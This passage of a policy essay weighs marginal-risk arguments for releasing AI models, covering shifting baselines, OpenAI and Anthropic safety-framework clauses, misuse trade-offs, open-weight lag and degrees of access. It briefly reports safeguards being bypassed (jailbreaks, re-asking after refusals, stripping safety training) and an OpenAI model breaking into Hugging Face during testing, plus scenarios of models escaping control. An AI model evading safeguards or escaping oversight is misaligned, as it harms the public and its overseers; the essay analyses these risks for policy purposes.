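Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because researchers can give a model to one group and not to another and compare the results, as in the laboratory trial with novices.

Other industries make similar comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues cite a principle from European transport regulation known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system that meets this standard leaves passengers no worse off, and each safety improvement raises the standard for the next system. By contrast, a developer that compares its model with the most dangerous one available is using a standard that gets weaker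 as models get more dangerous. Williams and colleagues remark that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### When a second model still adds risk

The argument that withholding a model protects nobody assumes that attackers would use something else and do equally well. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for this to be true of two equally capable models, and they doubt all three:

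- **Attackers know about the other model.** A gang may have heard only of the famous flaw-finder, and not of the obscure model that would serve it just as well.
- **Switching is easy.** Running an open-weight model can take suitable hardware and technical skill, whereas a hosted model may need only an account.
- **The two models are no more useful together than apart.** One model might be better at finding flaws and the other at writing attacks that exploit them.

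These conditions concern misuse. Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm its own users, whatever the first one does. Loss of control may be even worse. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model could double the probability of an escape, and escaped models might also help each other.

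This distinction helps in assessing an analogy from *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11% a year. The post dismisses marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems, but the laboratory would fail a proper test of marginal risk. Its accidents add to everyone else's, so closing it would remove nearly all of that 11%. The analogy works better against developers who assume their own model adds little risk just because other dangerous models exist.

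### How small steps add up

Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can lead to a bad result. Suppose hospitals suffer 100 serious break-ins a year, and six companies release flaw-finding models one after another. Each model is better than the last and raises the number of break-ins by 20%. Each company compares its model with what is available on the day of release and accepts an increase of up to 25%.

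| Release | Break-ins added per year | Total per year | Increase over the previous total | Increase over the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 24 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 29 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 35 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 41 | 249 | 20% | 149% |
| 6 | 50 | 299 | 20% | 199% |

All six models pass, and break-ins nearly triple (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99), even though every company followed its rule and made no mistakes in its estimates. Hospitals would have objected if somebody had proposed this increase at the start, but nobody had to propose it.

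The percentages don't show all of the growth, since the sixth release adds two and a half times as many break-ins as the first. If each company could add at most 25 break-ins a year, the first two models would pass and the third would fail. Stating the limit in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues advise, therefore helps, but six releases that each added 24 break-ins would still all pass and bring the total to 244.

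Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines may hide it. The accumulation is not inevitable, because defenders use flaw-finding models too, and a release may reduce break-ins if hospitals repair their software fast enough. The table covers the case where each release helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

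Marginal risk can also look small when the total risk is already very high. In the discussion below *Marginal risk is BS*, one participant reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagrees, giving the example of three developers who each independently pose an 80% risk. If they all risk causing the same catastrophe, its probability is 99.2% with three developers and 96% with two. The third developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The same is true of each developer, but if all three stopped, the whole risk would disappear.

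Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely enables" a disaster has the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's definition, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if the disaster "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, either model could enable the disaster without the other, so neither meets the definition.

### Three remedies

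One remedy is to keep the baseline constant, as OpenAI does by using the tools of 2021. If all six companies compared the risk with the original 100 break-ins and kept the 25% limit, the first model would pass and the second, at 44% above the baseline, would fail.

A fixed baseline works here because each new model is more dangerous than the one before. It works less well when the number of models grows. Suppose the six models are equally good and each attracts a different set of criminals, who commit 20 extra break-ins a year. Each model alone adds 20% to the original 100, so all six pass, even though together they raise the total to 220.

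Fixed baselines also go out of date. A model today might give novices much more help than the tools of 2021 did, yet offer nothing they couldn't download for free. Restricting it would then have the drawback that Kapoor and colleagues warned about. Help is also hard to measure against a 2021 baseline, because today's volunteers have used chatbots and today's search engines include AI-written answers. A developer could report comparisons with both a fixed baseline, to show how much the danger has grown, and a current one, to show what withholding the model would achieve.

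Another remedy is a cap on total risk. With a cap of 200 break-ins a year, the first three releases go ahead and bring the total to 173. The fourth would add 35 and exceed the cap, so its developer would need safeguards that prevent at least eight of them. Once the total reached 200, nobody could release a model that added any more. The cap stops risk from accumulating, but it treats developers unequally. The first three use up most of the allowance, and later developers face the strictest rules even if their models are more useful.

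A cap also requires an estimate of the total risk, which is harder to make when it covers more than one kind of harm. Ziosi and colleagues regard the acceptance of aggregate risk as an open problem. Financial losses, deaths and violations of rights may have no common unit, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Separate caps for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would avoid some of this difficulty.

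Under joint accounting, companies would pool their estimates and share responsibility for the total. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy from the law, in which someone works in five asbestos mines and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because the other four were more than enough. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death the owners caused together.

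Joint accounting for the six releases would start from the 199 extra break-ins and divide them among the companies by some rule, such as equally or by number of users. Each company would then have a reason to reduce the total. But the companies would have to reveal what their models can do and how often their safeguards fail, which companies often treat as secret. If some of the six models have open weights, nobody can recall them, and the only way to reduce the total may be to improve the hospitals' defences. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends less than full joint accounting. It proposes that developers state their baseline, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

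A cap combined with joint accounting addresses the accumulation of risk most directly, but it needs cooperation that doesn't yet exist. A company can adopt a fixed baseline on its own, and even an outdated baseline makes the growth in risk visible.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

A company may also relax its own safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered competitors' models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, defines its tiers by comparison with other models.

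Unlike the first version from 2023, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

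OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20%, and a less careful competitor could use that capacity to serve customers. Williams and colleagues find the reasoning intuitive but add that careful companies can benefit from customers' trust.

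Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but OpenAI would still have to keep some safeguards and meet all three conditions.

The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival still lets it weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30% and still meet the condition. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which OpenAI judges itself and without having defined "meaningfully".

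Williams and colleagues doubt that any company could make that judgment reliably. The company would have to establish three things, and commercial pressure encourages it to conclude that each is true. The first is that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, and a rival's model is harder to assess. The second is that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although rivals keep some of them secret. The third is that attackers gain nothing from a second source.

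The judgment is easier when the rival's model has open weights, because anyone can download and test it. It is easier still for precautions against theft, since there is little point in guarding a model's weights closely if thieves can download an equally capable model for free. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use comparisons with open models when deciding how to protect against theft, but is less clear about whether they may use them to justify weaker safeguards against misuse and accidents.

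Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, rivals' models can affect its decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must announce any formal adjustment to its requirements and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but these duties don't clearly apply if the group accepts weaker safeguards because similar models are already available.

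OpenAI may change the clause in the framework rewrite it announced in August 2026. It has recently been stricter than the clause would require. It wrote in November that it was pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to Williams and colleagues, the policy took rivals' actions into account only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. Even then, they say, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

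In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Koessler and colleagues had warned months earlier that if companies count the models they expect from rivals when judging risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. Anthropic came close to this practice by including developers that were only about to pass a threshold.

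Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

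Anthropic's argument has some force. If several companies are equally advanced, a pause by one may delay dangerous capabilities by only a few weeks, and its customers may move to a company with weaker safeguards. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure also gives the public false reassurance, so withdrawing it in advance may be more honest.

But the new condition depends on how close the competitors are, not on how dangerous the model is. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so nobody has to stop. If every developer adopted the same rule, all of them could continue even though each would prefer a general pause. Williams and colleagues describe how a single company that abandons safety norms can lead the others to lower their safeguards too. A unilateral promise to pause can't prevent a rival from going ahead, but it removes one of the rival's excuses for doing so.

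Both companies have since slowed down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents. These pauses show that a company can stop, at least briefly, without waiting for its rivals, but neither company has promised to do so again.

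A developer could instead promise to pause if its main rivals do. This would also depend on competitors, but it would give each company a reason to match the others' caution instead of their carelessness. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for shared safety standards is a partial step towards this, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce them. A company that can't check whether its rivals have paused has little reason to keep its own promise.

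## When restricting a capability does more good than harm

Restricting a model may be a mistake even when releasing it would clearly add to the danger, because the restriction also stops people who would have used it well. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) set out a framework for judging when a restriction does more good than harm. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, so the framework does not cover accidents or models that escape human control. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) published a journal version under the same title.

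### The misuse chain

Someone who wants to do harm with AI first needs the means, which usually include things other than AI. They then carry out the misuse, it harms people, and the police, courts or companies may respond. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse chain, and society can intervene at several points along it.

| Point in the chain | What society can do there | With the flaw-finder |
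|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Make the model worse at harmful tasks, filter its outputs, check its users, or limit access to the chips and research needed to build it | The developer refuses to write attacks for customers it has not checked |
| Other means | Restrict the materials, accounts or equipment that the misuse also requires | Hosting companies shut down the servers from which the gang runs its attacks |
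| Harm | Stop the misuse from spreading, or make it less damaging | Hospitals install the repairs and keep spare copies of their records |
| Response | Punish the culprits, compensate the victims, change the rules | Police trace the gang through the developer's logs |

Society mostly deals with deliberate harm after the fact, by catching and punishing people, partly because more facts are available by then. A developer often can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a thief or a security consultant, but the police can tell once someone has stolen the data. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell add that early measures can block whole classes of use. For example, a model that isn't allowed to write about violence can't help with a crime novel.

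Exceptions include treaties that restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons, and drones with built-in limits on where they can fly. Some early measures also work mainly by helping later ones. For example, if a developer keeps logs, a gang can still use a tool that finds software flaws, but the gang is easier to catch.

Rules at the response stage can also make other people take precautions. American law limits how much a cardholder can lose to credit card fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. A law that made software companies pay for break-ins through flaws they left unrepaired might give them a similar reason to protect hospitals.

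### Three conditions for a restriction

Anderljung and Hazell think that three conditions favour restricting a capability:

- **Other interventions are insufficient.** It is hard to defend against a nuclear weapon, and the threat of retaliation could lead to escalation, so governments try to limit who can get one.
- **The potential harm is high.** It may outweigh the benefits, as with an app made to undress people in photographs. Or it may be so severe in absolute terms that a precise restriction is worth its cost, even if the technology does more good than harm overall.
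- **A targeted restriction exists.** A developer that investigates only accounts with a long run of suspicious outputs will hardly affect anybody else.

The paper's abstract joins the conditions with "and", while the summary says restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. The looser wording makes more sense, because strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. An invisible watermark barely affects users, so preventing even a moderate harm can justify it. Withholding a model from everyone is justified only if the harm is very high and little else would prevent it.

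A total ban on the flaw-finder fails the third condition, because the company that makes the hospitals' software would lose the repairs the tool makes possible. A narrower restriction might pass. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting each output into a risk category and checking whether the user has the verification required for that category.

Targeted measures often work best when attackers don't know the details, just as speed cameras catch fewer drivers when their locations are known. But a nurse or security researcher whom the system wrongly blocks may never find out why, a drawback of secrecy that Anderljung and Hazell do not dwell on.

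### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every restriction on misuse also blocks some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and measure it by multiplying two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a legitimate use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught legitimate use)

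The Value Ratio is the total harm people do with the model divided by the total good. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more strongly the restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. (One sentence in the paper inverts this second ratio, but the formula and the argument need the version given here.) If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than good, ignoring the expense of running it.

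Suppose one use of the flaw-finder in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 90% of misuse and 2% of legitimate use. For every 100,000 uses, the filter stops 0.9 malicious ones and about 2,000 legitimate ones. It does more good than harm only if one misuse does more than 2,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 2,200, times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. The formula gives the same answer, since the Targetedness Ratio is 90 ÷ 2 = 45, and 99,999 ÷ 45 is about 2,200.

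Legitimate users far outnumber attackers, so even a filter that catches 90% of attackers and hinders 2% of everyone else does more good than harm only if stopping an attacker prevents much more harm than hindering a legitimate user causes. The break-even point changes a lot under other assumptions.

| What changes | How many times greater the harm of one misuse must be than the benefit of one legitimate use |
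|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,200 |
| One use in 1,000 is malicious | 22 |
| The filter stops only 0.2% of legitimate use | 220 |
| Four in five blocked attackers succeed with another model | 11,000 |
| Blocked legitimate users get half the benefit elsewhere | 1,100 |

If a legitimate use is worth £10 on average, the filter in the first row does more good than harm when the average misuse causes more than about £22,000 of damage. A successful attack on a hospital would easily cause more than that. However, the average includes failed attempts, so if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each success would have to cause more than about £2.2 million of damage to justify the filter.

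The formula gives a pound of harm and a pound of benefit the same weight, whereas HSE's "grossly disproportionate" test gives more weight to safety. Under that test, with the factor of five from the earlier example, the developer would have to install the filter once the average misuse did about £4,400 of damage.

Both ratios should include wider effects, though these are hard to count. Anderljung and Hazell worry that limits on access could stop academics from examining the most powerful models. Preventing misuse can also make a technology more useful. They cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it, which would make email much less useful.

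In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any calculation of this kind. They argue that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that restrictions prevent, that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and that there is no obvious way to put a number on the wrong of limiting people's freedom based on disputed beliefs.

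The objection is a good reason not to trust a ratio of 1.3, but it matters less when the ratio is enormous. If a pandemic would cost £1 trillion, the same filter on a biology model would do more good than harm even if only one attempted misuse in 45 million led to a pandemic. However, almost any filter would pass that test, including one that blocked a lot of useful medicine, and nobody knows the chance of a pandemic. The formula is more useful for comparing two filters against the same danger, because the unknown harm is then the same for both.

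### Toxins, images and phishing in 2026

Anderljung and Hazell apply the framework to three cases. The first is a 2021 experiment, published in 2022, in which Urbina and colleagues had a drug-discovery model generate 40,000 toxic molecules. They used a 2015 laptop and a model built from public data and software, and only had to swap a 1 and a 0 to make the model produce toxic molecules instead of safe ones.

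Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions are justified here because poison can reach people in too many ways to guard against them all, and punishment comes too late. They suggest hosting such models so that the owner can log requests and filter out highly toxic molecules, with an approval process for scientists who work on antidotes. They think it probably matters even more to restrict the physical means, for instance by having chemical suppliers screen their orders.

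The reasoning still holds in 2026, but few developers have followed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A filter on a new hosted model would do little to prevent misuse of tools that people have already downloaded. The advice about suppliers remains more useful, because someone who has a list of poisons would still have to make one of them.

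Anderljung and Hazell reached a more mixed conclusion about harmful images. They expected filters on the wording of requests to block more innocent requests than harmful ones. Such a filter might reject "breast stroke" yet allow "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid". They preferred invisible watermarks, and fingerprints that identify which user made an image, because these help social media companies label or remove the image. They also wanted developers to delay broad releases until there were good ways to detect the output. However, they thought apps designed to make explicit fakes of real people should not exist.

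The European Union's new rules on intimate imagery similarly treat purpose-built systems more strictly than general image generators. Software that examines the finished picture can avoid the problem with "breast stroke", but it can't check for consent. Watermarks help less when people run a generator on their own computers and can remove the marks. So the conclusion mostly stands for hosted generators and is weaker for open ones.

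Anderljung and Hazell were most doubtful about restrictions on spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a personalised message that seems to come from somebody the victim trusts. A phishing email can look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too. Detecting AI-written text did not help much either. OpenAI's classifier at the time caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of about 3, compared with 45 for the invented filter above. They suggested investigating users who repeatedly write suspicious messages, but thought better email defences might work best, such as checking whether a sender's address imitates that of a known contact.

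That conclusion is stronger now. GPT-4, the leading model when the paper appeared, scores 126 on a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. Anyone can download a model far more capable than the ones Anderljung and Hazell had in mind, so a refusal by a hosted model prevents few phishing emails. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from better models.

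### If the capability spreads anyway

The phishing case illustrates a general objection to restrictions, which is that other developers soon catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner directs this objection at proposals to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading, as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. She agrees that terrorists could cause a catastrophe by misusing advanced models, but she objects to this remedy.

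Helen Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to guide a novice through an attack on the US power grid. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so governments can keep track of them. The first model to reach a fixed capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but only a couple of years later, a high-end gaming chip is often enough.

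She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. A policy restricting a fixed AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". To keep a capability from spreading for longer than that, they argue, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even hosted ones, then keep adding controls as training became cheaper. If society relied on these restrictions alone, a single technical breakthrough could leave it undefended.

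Kapoor and Narayanan also think such restrictions are unfair, because they burden companies that make useful tools instead of the criminals who misuse them, and do so before there is clear evidence of harm. One of their examples is encryption software, whose export the US government restricted for fear that criminals would use it. The government later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The history is mixed, though. They acknowledge that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

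Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who report flaws, repairing software faster, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures help whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. But they require laws, money and cooperation among many organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been poor at this. Until a resilience programme is funded, restricting the model would give at least some protection to a hospital that cannot afford security staff.

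In practice, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which she also favours. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) combines the two approaches, proposing degrees of openness based on a model's assessed risk and more investment in society's preparedness.

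There is a deeper disagreement about loss of control. Toner says her argument does not apply to it, because people have long experience with criminals who have better tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such a catastrophe as speculative. They want open models for competition and resilience, but concede that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has a reason to limit the most advanced models, even if any given capability eventually spreads.

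### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and the capability becoming widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier or by delaying open releases. If testers see a capability coming three months before the first model has it, and open-weight models catch up five months after that model, defenders have eight months to prepare.

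Several estimates from 2026 address the second part. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a May finding that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag for Chinese models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

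Two estimates address how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks and also simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability to assess a newer model.

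| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

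The estimates support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that the gap is a few months, though for cyber it may be over half a year. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get their best performance. It also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

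When a capability reaches open-weight models, it is often cheap to use and poorly protected. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI compared. With two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost $46 and $1.19. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

A test result from December shows how much may depend on the next few months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said it saw no evidence that progress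 in cyber capabilities will slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The test made the attack easier in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, no human team was defending the network, one standard Windows protection was disabled, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

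OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one with similar abilities would arrive between January and April 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. That is enough time for a software company to fix many flaws, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment that no longer gets software fixes.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or the necessary changes could be very hard to make. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer because people would already have the models.

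### When a capability favours defenders

Whether a delay does more good than harm depends partly on how well defenders can use the same capability. Software defenders can often use it very well. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because a program's makers have better access to its code than attackers do.

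The flaw-finder gives defenders similar advantages. The hospital-software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every hospital that installs it. A program also contains a limited number of flaws. Anderljung and Hazell mention the argument that a defender who tried hard enough could eventually become invulnerable, if code can be written without flaws.

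But a fuzzer only finds places where software fails. The models in the Zero Energy test also formed theories about the network, built their own tools and carried out the attack. So society's experience with fuzzers is weaker evidence about these models than about the flaw-finder, which stops at a short demonstration. Even the earlier changes were rough, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders may win eventually, but hospitals could suffer badly in the first year. A short delay that gives defenders the model first therefore has a good chance of doing more good than harm.

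Defending against biological threats takes much longer than patching software. If a model designs a pathogen in an afternoon, people still have to develop a vaccine for it. Toner's suggestions include vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Most of these would take far longer than a few months.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also has to work slowly. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can act now by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Anderljung and his co-authors also mention DNA screening, but as a restriction on another means in the misuse chain. Both sides want this measure, so part of the argument between restriction and resilience is about labels. However, an attacker needs only one supplier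 that doesn't screen orders, and after that only the slow defences remain.

An invented example shows how this affects the value of a delay. Suppose defences take 6 months to prepare against a new cyber capability and 30 months against a new biological one, and a restriction delays attackers by 5 months in both cases. The restriction cuts the time people are exposed from 6 months to 1 in the cyber case, and from 30 months to 25 in the biological case.

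The restriction removes five months of danger in both cases, which is nearly all of the cyber danger but only five of the 30 months of biological danger. If each month of biological danger is ten times as harmful, the biological restriction still prevents ten times as much harm. People who want it are thinking of those five months, while people who say that a few months make little difference are thinking of the 25 that remain.

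The 25 months are also a reason to make the biological restriction last longer. That requires developers of open-weight models to take part, because one unrestricted release would end the restriction. Keeping it in place may do less harm than keeping a restriction on the flaw-finder, because very few people need help with the most dangerous steps of making a pathogen, while every company that writes software has a use for a list of its own flaws.

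## Degrees of access between full release and none

The flaw-finder's developer has many options between letting anyone download the model and never building it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes openness as a gradient from models only their developer can use to models anyone can download. The table divides that range into levels, from most to least open, and adds a final level at which the developer stops training.

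| Level of access | Risk it lowers | What it costs users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Dependence on one company, and exposure of private data to it | Little beyond the hardware | Anyone can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Open service with usage rules | Casual misuse, since the developer can cut people off and repair the model | Their data passes through the developer's computers, and the service may end | Attackers ignore the rules until somebody notices |
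| Service with refusals and filters | Misuse by people with little skill or patience | The model turns down some innocent requests | Users rephrase the request, change language or split up the task |
| Identity checks and rate limits (caps on the number of requests) | Anonymous misuse, and misuse that takes many requests | Paperwork, delay and loss of anonymity | Criminals use stolen identities or spread the work over many accounts |
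| Trusted access for vetted users | Misuse of the most dangerous abilities | Honest people who can't pass the vetting go without | An impostor passes, or a thief takes over a member's account |
| A small group of partners | The same, with few enough users to watch closely | Nearly everyone goes without | Attackers get a similar model before the partners have repaired much |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Nobody outside benefits or can examine the model | Staff misuse it, thieves steal the weights, or the model escapes |
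| No further training | Dangers from abilities that the model does not have yet | Everyone loses the improvements, perhaps including safer behaviour | Other developers carry on, and the existing model is as dangerous as before |

A developer can combine levels. The flaw-finder might explain old flaws to everybody but write new attacks only for vetted users.

The safest level of access depends on the danger. Published weights suit a government that worries about relying on a foreign company, and OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends them for institutions whose data cannot leave the country. The levels in the middle of the table mainly reduce misuse by outsiders, but do much less about a model that acts on its own. For example, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, when the company had not released it to anyone.

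### Refusals, filters and monitoring

Most of the safeguards on public services are older than the current models. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* surveyed them in the GPT-4 era. Besides refusals, filters, monitoring and the removal of harmful training data, developers began each conversation with hidden instructions telling the model to ignore harmful requests. Their software could also generate several answers and show only the one scored least harmful. If a user kept setting off the filters, the developer could send a warning, limit their access or ban the account.

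None of these was reliable. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety and cut its rule-breaking responses by 82%, yet people found ways around the safeguards within 24 hours of release. Developers have since improved their safeguards. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI says Astra is substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

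When a model's weights are published, its filters and hidden instructions are part of the software around the model, and Clifford notes that users can often disable them by changing a few lines of code. Users can also undo the model's safety training. In one study he cites, researchers reversed it in several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Removing harmful data before training holds up better because there is no safeguard to disable, though a determined user can try to teach the model what it missed.

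### Capability, user and purpose

A developer that offers several levels of access has to decide which one applies to each request. Suppose three people ask the flaw-finder for a working attack on the hospitals' record-keeping program. One is anonymous, one maintains the program, and one is a penetration tester hired by a hospital to break into its network and report the weak points.

Because the flaw-finder's attacks work, the developer gives the three users different levels of access. If the attacks never worked, it could answer all three without distinguishing between them. The developer refuses the anonymous user. The maintainer gets an attack that runs against a test copy of the program. The penetration tester may attack the hospital's real machines, but only those in the contract and only while the contract lasts.

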